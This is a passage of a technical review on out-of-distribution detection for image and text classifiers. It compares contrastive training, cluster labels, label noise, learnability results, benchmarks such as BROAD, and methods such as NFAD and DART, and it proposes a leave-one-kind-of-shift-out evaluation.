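Supervised contrastive training, which needs no second model, raised the average out-of-domain error on the eight single-domain datasets. One likely reason is that the images it draws together and those it pushes apart all come from the same domain. A feature that records "this is a tissue slide" has the same value for every image, so it cannot help the network tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The random recolouring during training also encourages the network to ignore differences in style.

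CIFAR-10 is different because its animals and vehicles appear in varied settings, and features that separate the classes also carry information about the kind of scene. This may explain why the method worked so well for Sun and colleagues on that dataset.

A lack of pretraining may explain part of the failure. Yang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights, while *Domain Feature Collapse* describes the contrastive one as trained from scratch. This difference would matter most on small datasets. On waste, with about 2,300 training images, contrastive training raised the nearest-neighbour error on other domains from 31.8% to 70.7%. On food, with about 50,000 training images, it lowered the error from 62.8% to 44.1%.

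Contrastive training helped nearest-neighbour distance detect unseen classes, lowering the average in-domain error from 70.3% to 64.7%. The Mahalanobis results are less reliable. For colon tissue against other domains, *Domain Feature Collapse* reports an error of 57.1% and Yang and colleagues report 4.1%, even though the two papers describe nearly the same training procedure. Their nearest-neighbour results for that dataset agree closely, at 21.8% and 22.0%.

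The domain filter worked as well with the contrastive network as with the others. With nearest-neighbour distance, it lowered the contrastive network's out-of-domain error from 32.9% to 3.2%. One would expect this if the missing evidence was available in DINOv2's features but hard to extract from the contrastive ones.

### Clusters as labels

Domain filtering and teacher guidance both start from human labels. Garg and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization* that a detector mainly needs consistent labels, whether or not they match real categories. They call a label consistent if it follows a rule the network can learn and apply to new images.

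Their method first trains an encoder without labels on the ID images. On the small datasets, the encoder learns to give two altered copies of an image similar features while keeping the individual features from duplicating one another. The k-means algorithm then divides the images into a chosen number of clusters, and a classifier learns to predict each image's cluster. To detect OOD images, Garg and Wang measure how strongly an image activates one block of the classifier:

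$$f(x)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{\sum_{w,h}\max\big(z_c(w,h),0\big)^2}$$

Here $z_c(w,h)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(w,h)$, and $C$ is the number of channels. ID images tend to activate the block strongly, so a low value indicates an OOD image. The method chooses the block by comparing each block's response to ID images with its response to altered versions of those images, so it requires no OOD data.

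A small pilot study compared three kinds of labels for handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD data. Random labels gave a test accuracy of 10.7% and an AUROC of 0.843, labels from clustering the raw images gave 94.2% and 0.932, and the true labels gave 99.5% and 0.974. Garg and Wang read this as evidence that a more learnable rule produces better detection. But random labels also gave an AUROC well above chance, which means much of the signal did not depend on learning a rule.

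On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best classifier trained on clusters had an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.938 for the best one trained on true labels. Combining three cluster-trained networks, with 5, 10 and 20 clusters, gave an AUROC of 0.964, while combining three networks trained on the true labels gave only 0.943. Combining the cluster-trained networks helps more because each clustering divides the images differently. One clustering, for example, separated pictures of whole birds from pictures of birds' heads.

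On ImageNet, clusters of DINO features gave an average AUROC of 0.904 on four OOD datasets, compared with 0.772 for SSD and 0.841 for nearest-neighbour distance. These detectors differ in both features and scoring method, so the result does not show how much the clusters alone help.

Garg and Wang recommend choosing the number of clusters by the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 20 clusters gave the smallest gap and the highest AUROC, while 200 clusters gave an AUROC of only 0.790. Test accuracy alone would have been misleading on CIFAR-100, where 10 clusters gave a higher test accuracy than 200 (88.7% versus 79.0%) but a lower AUROC (0.745 versus 0.862). Cluster labels can be easy to learn but too coarse for detection. Choosing the encoder is also difficult, because Garg and Wang compare encoders by nearest-neighbour accuracy, which normally requires true labels.

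The deployed detector needs only one network, or three for the combined version. But its classifier outputs cluster numbers, so a hospital that also wants diagnoses would need another classifier. Clustering also does not prevent label blindness. If the features contain no information about facial expression, the clusters will not reflect it. Garg and Wang acknowledge that true labels tend to work better than clusters, particularly for unseen classes from the same dataset. Their claim is therefore best supported for OOD images from other datasets, where the detector does not have to separate images along the boundaries between human categories.

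### Labels that are wrong

Cluster labels may disagree with human categories, but a network can predict them from the image. Annotation mistakes are often harder to predict. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied how such mistakes affect out-of-distribution detection by applying 20 detection scores to 396 classifiers. They trained three architectures on 22 sets of labels with three random seeds, and saved two versions of each network.

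Some label sets contained mistakes by human annotators. For each one, the researchers made two artificial versions with the same error rate. In the first, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the second, the errors mixed up the same classes at the same rates as the human mistakes, but fell on random images within each class. The table shows some of the AUROCs for CIFAR-10.

| Score | Clean labels | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% class-based errors | 40% uniform errors |
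|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 0.892 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.880 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.774 |

Even a 9% label error rate lowered every AUROC in the table. This is compatible with Garg and Wang's claim, because such errors make labels both less accurate and less consistent. The three kinds of 40% error are a better test because they differ in predictability. Human mistakes depend partly on what an image looks like, while uniform errors have no pattern. If consistency is what matters, uniform errors should lower AUROC the most.

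Uniform errors harmed the energy score more than human mistakes did, but they harmed the Mahalanobis score less. On a dataset of clothing photographs, uniform errors even raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.871 to 0.924, while lowering the energy score's from 0.852 to 0.766. Consistency therefore seems to matter more for scores based on the classifier's outputs than for scores based on distances between features.

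Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that most scores poorly separate OOD images from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Noisy labels produce more such mistakes, so a developer has a reason to correct the labels before adding a more elaborate detector. However, their OOD datasets overlapped little in content with the training classes, so the experiments do not show how label errors affect detection of closely related unseen classes.

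### The remaining error on unseen classes

Neither domain filtering nor teacher guidance comes close to solving in-domain detection. Even the guided ResNet-50 would flag about 59% of ordinary images to catch 95% of images from unseen classes. A hospital could reduce false alarms by accepting a lower catch rate, but with an average AUROC of 0.776, no threshold gives both a high catch rate and few false alarms.

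Results also vary widely between datasets. With guidance and the Mahalanobis score, the in-domain error was 26.4% on colon tissue, 74.4% on food and 93.5% on kidney tissue, where the detector was almost useless. Better classification does not explain the successes. On colon tissue, guidance lowered the error by 14 points while classification accuracy stayed at 99.7%, and on rocks it raised accuracy by 7.7 points while the error stayed near 84%.

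A system with either repair should therefore not treat an accepted image as confirmed to belong to a known class. This is especially easy to forget with the domain filter, because its excellent results on satellite photographs or X-rays don't show whether it can detect a rare disease on an ordinary slide. Where new classes are likely, people would still need to review some of the accepted images.

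Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining error to overlap between known and unseen classes that share equipment and visual style, and they think better feature geometry cannot remove this overlap. They did not use an oracle probe, so their results don't show whether the features lack the information needed to separate these classes or the scores fail to use it. If the information is missing, the encoder needs different training, perhaps on more classes or on unlabelled images from the same field. If it is present, a few labelled examples of unfamiliar classes might be enough to learn a score that uses it, though only for classes that resemble those examples.

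## Whether self-supervised features detect unfamiliar kinds of shift

A score trained on labelled examples of OOD inputs should work mainly on inputs like those examples. Self-supervised features might reveal a broader range of shifts, including ones nobody anticipated, because their training doesn't depend on one set of classes.

In a fair test of whether self-supervised features detect unfamiliar kinds of shift, the developer fixes the encoder, the score and the threshold before testing. The test inputs come from a kind of shift that influenced none of those choices, whether through the pretraining data, the augmentations, the images used to compare scores or the images used to set the threshold. A kind of shift here means the process that makes an input unusual, such as a new class, a different scanner, added noise, a deliberate attack or an image generator.

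A new OOD dataset often contains a familiar kind of shift. Suppose a hospital chooses DINOv2 because its features separate tissue slides from photographs of textures and scenes. Photographs of food would be a new dataset, but the shift would still be from tissue slides to ordinary photographs. Detecting them would be weak evidence that the detector can recognize slides from a new scanner or a tumour type missing from training. In a clear case of poor transfer, Li and colleagues found that the feature directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures worse.

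### What a guarantee would require

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on ID data can carry a guarantee for a whole collection of possible ID and OOD distributions. They measure a detection rule $h$ by its risk:

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on ID inputs, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of OOD inputs that the rule accepts. Detection is learnable if, for every choice of distributions from the collection, the algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk that any available rule can reach as the ID sample grows.

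No method can learn the best detection rule from ID data alone for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. Suppose inputs have one feature, and ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 2. OOD values are spread evenly between 1 and 3 at hospital A, and between −1 and 1 at hospital B. If 60% of inputs at each hospital are OOD, the best rule for A accepts only values from 0 to 1 and misclassifies 20% of inputs. At B, the same rule misclassifies 50%, while a rule that accepts only values from 1 to 2 misclassifies 20%. ID values have the same distribution at both hospitals, so collecting more ID data can't show a developer which rule to use.

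The overlap between ID and OOD values causes the problem in this example, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For ordinary neural networks without overlap, they obtain a guarantee only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are $256^{12{,}288}$ possible 64-by-64 colour images, so the guarantee has no practical use. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also derive impossibility results in a version of the theory that fits the usual evaluation metrics.

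Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, separate two kinds of guarantee. A uniform guarantee fixes in advance how many ID examples are enough for every case in the collection. A non-uniform guarantee lets that number depend on the data. They show that even the weaker, non-uniform guarantee is impossible if the only assumption is that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap. Further assumptions make detection possible:

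| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| A smooth probability density for ID or OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| A convex ID region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex ID region and a density for ID inputs | Yes | No |

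Their basic procedure accepts an input only if no distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it as OOD. With a known gap $\tau$, this becomes a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts anything within $\tau$ of a training example. If $\tau$ is 1 and the training values are 2, 3.5 and 7, the rule accepts values from 1 to 4.5 and from 6 to 8. It never accepts an OOD input, because every OOD input is more than $\tau$ from every ID value. It rejects some ID inputs at first, but fewer as training examples fill in the ID region. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues works in the limit of unlimited data when there is a gap and the feature space is closed and bounded.

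A detector that works on features can detect a shift only if the shift changes the features. Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to illustrate how label training can produce features that a shift leaves unchanged. In the model, a linear encoder $A$ learns to separate two classes while a penalty keeps its weights small. The best encoder responds only to the direction that separates the classes. If a change of domain moves an image by $\delta$ at right angles to that direction, then $A\delta = 0$, and the OOD image has the same features as the original.

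Self-supervised features may preserve the gap for a new domain but leave none for a new class. Similarly, the no-free-generalization result shows that any encoder that discards information fails on some distinction. A developer cannot measure the gap for a kind of shift that has never occurred, and so cannot use the theorems to certify a detector against it. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a universal algorithm and that different situations need different ones.

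Reducing the features to a single score can make a detector miss further shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that for almost any single score, there are OOD distributions that produce exactly the same scores as the ID data. Suppose ID inputs form a round cloud and the score is the distance from its centre. OOD inputs with the same spread of distances, all to the right of the centre, are easy to see on a plot, but the score's AUROC is 0.5. The paper's detector, DISC, instead measures the difference between an image and a diffusion model's reconstructions of it in several ways, at many noise levels. This gives it more chances to detect a shift and can also help to identify the type.

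### Attacks, generated images and corruptions

Most OOD benchmarks for images concentrate on unseen classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a broader one called BROAD, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and five kinds of shift:

- Unseen classes come from three existing datasets, including iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.
- Adversarial attacks add small changes to ImageNet photographs in order to fool a classifier.
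- Generated images come from BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, with 25 images per ImageNet class from each.
- Corruptions add blur, noise, snow or brightness at the highest of five strengths.
- Images with several labels show at least two ImageNet classes, each filling a substantial part of the picture.

The next table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and DICE computes the energy score after removing many of the weights in the final layer. The researchers devised the combined score themselves.

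| Score | Unseen classes | Attacks | Generated | Corruptions | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| GradNorm | 0.909 | 0.652 | 0.722 | 0.850 | 0.696 |
| DICE | 0.557 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.612 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
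| Combined score | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

Scores that detected unseen classes well did not reliably detect other kinds of shift. ViM was among the best scores on unseen classes and among the worst on attacks, even though one of the attacks cut this classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 0.4%. Averaging the Mahalanobis score over all layers gave the best results on attacks and corruptions, but it usually ranked images with several labels as more ordinary than normal ImageNet images.

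The combined score treats the outputs of eight existing scores as a new set of features. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to those outputs on about 45,000 held-out ImageNet images, keeping only the correctly classified ones, so that an unusual combination of scores would stand out even if each score alone looked normal. They used only ID data to choose the scores and fit the mixture. The combined score's average AUROC was 0.844, against 0.776 for the best single score. The gain was smaller with a ResNet-50. The text reports 4.0 points, but the results table includes a stronger single score, which reduces the gain to 1.9 points.

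BROAD fixes its scores before testing and covers varied shifts, but both of its networks are label-trained classifiers. It includes CADET, a score from a self-supervised detector that measures how similar altered copies of an image remain. With the transformer's features, CADET had an AUROC of 0.797 on corruptions and only 0.209 on unseen classes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also suspect that CSI would have trouble with attacks, because it treats a long output vector as a sign of familiarity and an attack may produce unusually long vectors. Neither point shows how a frozen model such as DINOv2 would do on these kinds of shift.

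Attacks are especially hard to detect because the attacker can adapt after the developer has finalized the detector. Earlier work cited by Guille-Escuret and colleagues showed that an attack aimed at the detector itself usually escapes detection. DINOv2's weights are public, so an attacker could search directly for an altered image whose features resemble those of ordinary training images. Good results against standard attacks would therefore not show that the features resist an attacker who knows the detector uses them.

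Studies have tested frozen self-supervised features directly on unseen classes, and many of the results are discouraging, including those on single-domain datasets and Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### Background and meaning in text

Text offers a clearer comparison, because researchers have tested models trained without labels on several kinds of shift. Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which help to predict the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not. In film reviews, "beautifully" is semantic for a classifier of positive and negative reviews, while "movie" is background. If the two groups are independent and the background does not depend on the label $y$, then

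$$p(y|x) \propto p(\phi_b|y)\,p(\phi_s|y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s|y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. A perfect classifier's confidence would not change if "book" replaced "movie" throughout a review.

Arora and colleagues compared the MSP of a fine-tuned classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model that learns to predict the next word. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text of $T$ words or word pieces:

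$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t|x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

The researchers continued training GPT-2 on the in-distribution texts without class labels. If the model gives every word in a text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity on that text is 4.

| ID data | OOD data | Main shift | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Classifier accuracy, ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
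| Five news topics | Other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | Not applicable |
| Four encyclopedia classes | Other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | Not applicable |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8%, 94.4% |
| Long film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 | 95.5%, 95.4% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Multi-NLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 | 90.1%, 77.9% |
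| Multi-NLI | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | 84.8%, 76.5% |

MSP was better on both semantic shifts, while perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all but the last row. Perplexity is therefore sensitive to many changes that MSP misses, but not all. Language models assign high probability to repeated phrases, so a strange text with a lot of repetition can have low perplexity. The two methods also use different networks and different scores, so the absence of labels is only one possible explanation for the results.

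*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of label training. It applies the same distance scores to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, before and after fine-tuning on class labels. The table gives AUROCs for the frozen model and for ordinary fine-tuning.

| ID data | OOD data | Frozen, nearest neighbour | Frozen, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis |
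|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| Some news topics | Other news topics | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.877 |

The frozen model was nearly perfect when the OOD texts came from another dataset. With newsgroup posts as the ID data and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID texts, it missed none of the OOD texts in six of seven datasets. On unseen news topics, it did worse than the fine-tuned model, and with the Mahalanobis score it missed 93.9% of the OOD texts. Yang and colleagues later found the same pattern with DINOv2 on images.

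Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the features cluster. The frozen model puts each dataset in its own region, and fine-tuning splits the ID region into one cluster per class. OOD texts then tend to fall between those clusters. The exact size of the effect on unseen topics is less certain, because the results table gives identical figures for two fine-tuning methods. But a third method gave similar results, so the direction of the effect seems right.

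Detection also depends on the choice of score. On unseen topics, the same frozen features gave 0.816 with nearest-neighbour distance but 0.550 with the Mahalanobis score. The features therefore contained useful information about the topics that the Mahalanobis score largely failed to capture. A poor result with one score does not prove that an encoder's features cannot be used to detect a kind of shift.

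RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2 have about 110 to 120 million parameters, so these results may not hold for much larger language models. Balachandran still found the same difficulty with closely related topics in 2026 experiments with text models.

### Which kinds were already in pretraining

None of these results clearly meets the requirement that the developer's choices be independent of the kind of shift. Uppaal and colleagues chose RoBERTa partly because earlier studies had found that its varied pretraining data helped with OOD detection, and they took their benchmark from two of those studies. They did not train the model on the OOD texts, but earlier success on similar tests influenced their choice of encoder.

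Pretraining data create a similar problem. RoBERTa's training text probably included many news articles and film reviews, and DINOv2's training images probably included photographs like those in most of the out-of-domain test sets. The chest X-rays were meant as an exception, but they are a limited test of unfamiliar shifts because a grey X-ray differs from a colour photograph or a tissue slide in many obvious ways.

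Prior exposure can also make a kind of shift harder to detect. For example, augmentations such as blurring and recolouring train the network to ignore those changes. Similarly, a model trained on recent web images may have processed many generated pictures without learning to separate them from photographs, because its training task doesn't require it to.

| Kind of shift | Likely exposure during pretraining |
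|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs from another domain | Extensive |
| Unseen classes | Common for everyday objects, less so for rare diseases |
| Blur and colour changes | Often built into the augmentations |
| Generated images | Depends on when the developers collected the data |
| Attacks on a particular network | Unlikely, since the attacker needs that network or a similar one first |
| A new scanner | Unlikely if the scanner appeared after training |

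Success that depends on earlier exposure to a kind of image gives little reason to expect success on kinds the model has never encountered. It is still useful if varied pretraining makes DINOv2 good at recognizing satellite photographs, and the reason a detector works may not matter to a hospital.

### The cost of sensitivity

Features that change with every difference in an image also change when the difference is harmless. Suppose ID anomaly scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID slides. If a new scanner raises every score by 1, the detector flags 26% of the slides, or 64% if it raises them by 2, even though the classifier might still diagnose every slide correctly.

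In the text results above, perplexity separated business reviews from short film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews than on its own test data. Perplexity would score very well on a benchmark that counts all background shift as OOD, but it would give many useless warnings to a user who wanted them only when the classifier was likely to fail. MSP, with an AUROC of 0.575, would give far fewer.

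In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) tried to remove harmless variation from self-supervised features used in factory inspection. Their detector compares a frozen DINOv3 model's features with a second network's reconstruction of them. The second network was trained only on images of normal products, so a large difference, or residual, suggests a defect, but changes in lighting and background can also produce large residuals.

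To find the feature directions that respond to such changes, the researchers altered normal images in brightness, contrast, colour and background and recorded how the DINOv3 features moved. They kept the 32 main directions out of 768. If the columns of $V$ contain those directions, the filtered residual and the share of the original residual that the filter removes are

$$r' = r - VV^\top r,\qquad f = \frac{\lVert VV^\top r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

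For example, if the residual for two features is (3, 4) and lighting affects only the first feature, the filter leaves (0, 4) and removes 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length.

Ideally, the filter would remove a large share of the residuals from normal areas and little from defects. On AeBAD-S, a dataset in which background, lighting and viewpoint change between training and testing, it removed 42.1% of the residuals from normal areas and 42.0% from defects. Thirty-two random directions would have contained about 4% of the residuals. The direction that best distinguished the average defect from the average normal area had a 58.1% overlap with the filtered directions. DINOv2 features and those of a label-trained convolutional network showed similar overlap between defects and harmless changes.

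The filter can still help because it shrinks defects and normal areas by similar proportions, which preserves most of the contrast between them. It also removes more when conditions change. In normal areas, it removed 40% without a shift, 44% with new lighting and 52% with new backgrounds. Cao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.910 for whole images on AeBAD-S, the best result published at the time. To locate defects within an image, they use a milder filter that leaves the most localized directions unchanged.

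The method needs no examples of defects, but someone must decide which changes are harmless. A change of colour may come from a new lamp in one factory and be the defect in another. The researchers report that the filter also helped with changes they had not modelled. However, the filter only removes unwanted sensitivity, so it cannot make the features sensitive to a defect they do not register.

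The same change in conditions can affect both ID and OOD inputs, as when fog covers familiar and unfamiliar vehicles. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 types of corruption to both groups. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, scores that rely on stored training statistics, such as Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest-neighbour distance, fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. Corruption moved the ID images away from the stored features, so distance from those features no longer separated them from OOD images.

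The two groups were still separable along a line between their average features, but the direction of that line changed with the corruption. The researchers' method, DART, estimates it during use. It starts with MSP to make a rough division of the first batch into ID and OOD, averages the features of each group, and updates the averages as new batches arrive. If $d_I$ and $d_O$ are an input's distances from the ID and OOD averages, its score is

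$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$

An input at distances of 2 and 6 scores 0.75, which indicates that it is in-distribution. DART combines these scores across several layers and occasionally checks whether it has swapped the two groups. On the ImageNet benchmark, DART improved AUROC by at least 9 points under corruption and by about 5 points on clean images.

DART adapts to the test data, so its results do not support the claim about fixed detectors. The method also needs OOD inputs that form a recognizable group. In the main experiments, half of every batch was OOD. A hospital that receives one unusual slide in a thousand would have far fewer OOD inputs to average. The results do show that a fixed score can fail even when the features still separate OOD from in-distribution inputs well.

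### How the mix of shifts decides the winner

Benchmarks often average results over several OOD datasets, so the choice of datasets can determine which detector comes first. Yang and colleagues report FPR@95 values of 1.09% out-of-domain and 81.21% in-domain for frozen DINOv2. Their teacher-guided ResNet-50 has 13.94% and 59.07%. If a benchmark gives weight $w$ to the out-of-domain result, the averages are equal when

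$$1.09w + 81.21(1-w) = 13.94w + 59.07(1-w)$$

which gives $w = 22.14/34.99$, or about 63%.

| Out-of-domain weight | Frozen DINOv2 | Teacher-guided ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 36.5% |
| 63.3% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 18.5% |

The exact crossover is uncertain because the appendix's results for individual datasets imply averages of 15.6% and 63.2% for the guided network, which would make the two detectors tie at about 55%. In either case, a benchmark designer could make either detector win without changing any measurements.

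Each FPR@95 here is the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of a particular OOD group. The in-domain and out-of-domain figures therefore come from different thresholds, so these weighted averages are not the error rates of a deployed detector, which has one threshold and one false alarm rate on ID images. To catch at least 95% of both groups, the detector must use the stricter threshold. Its average false alarm rate would then be at least 81% for frozen DINOv2 and 59% for the guided network, regardless of the mix of the two groups.

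The mix also affects comparisons between scores on the same type of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, for convolutional networks, scores based on class margins did best on near-OOD data, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shifts grew larger. An average over near and far datasets would hide this change.

### Leaving out one kind at a time

A better test would hide an entire kind of shift from the developer, then repeat the process for every kind. It could work as follows:

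1. Group the OOD datasets by the process that produced them, with several datasets in each group.
2. Leave out one group, and choose the encoder, layers, score and settings using only the remaining groups and the ID data.
3. Set the threshold on held-out ID data, for example to accept 95% of it.
4. Measure the share of the omitted group that the detector accepts.
5. Repeat for every group and report the worst result, along with the individual ones.

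If $d_{-k}$ is the detector chosen without group $k$, and $m_k$ is the share of that group it accepts, the main result is

$$\max_k \, m_k(d_{-k})$$

The evaluation should separately report false alarms on harmless changes, such as a new scanner that does not affect the diagnosis. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging everything that looks different.

None of the benchmarks described above runs this test, but the published BROAD results allow a small version of it, using AUROC instead of a fixed threshold. For each kind of shift, one can pick the single score with the highest average on the other four kinds and then look up its result on the omitted one. With the vision transformer and the 17 single scores in BROAD, this gives:

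| Omitted kind | Score chosen on the other four | Average on those four | AUROC on the omitted kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | DICE | 0.760 | 0.557 |
| Attacks | GradNorm | 0.794 | 0.652 |
| Generated images | Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.797 | 0.690 |
| Corruptions | Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.761 | 0.833 |
| Several labels | Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.857 | 0.261 |

The score with the best average on four kinds of shift had the worst result on the fifth, images with several labels. Someone who evaluated detectors without those images would have chosen one that does much worse than chance on them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built their combined score from ID data alone, and it never fell below 0.733 with the transformer. The version designed for ResNet-50 fell to 0.608 with that network, again on images with several labels.

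This small version varies only the score and keeps the network the same. Many of the scores were designed with unseen classes in mind, so leaving that kind of shift out of the selection doesn't remove its influence. Five kinds of shift are also a small sample, and good results on all five would not rule out failure on a sixth.

For self-supervised features, the hardest step is excluding a kind of shift from the pretraining data. Retraining a model such as DINOv2 for each omitted kind would take a great deal of compute, and searching its 142 million training images for every example of a kind would be unreliable. An easier approach is to fix the encoder, score and threshold, then collect images from scanners, generators and manufacturing processes that first appear afterward. Those images could not have been in the pretraining data, although some might closely resemble images that were.
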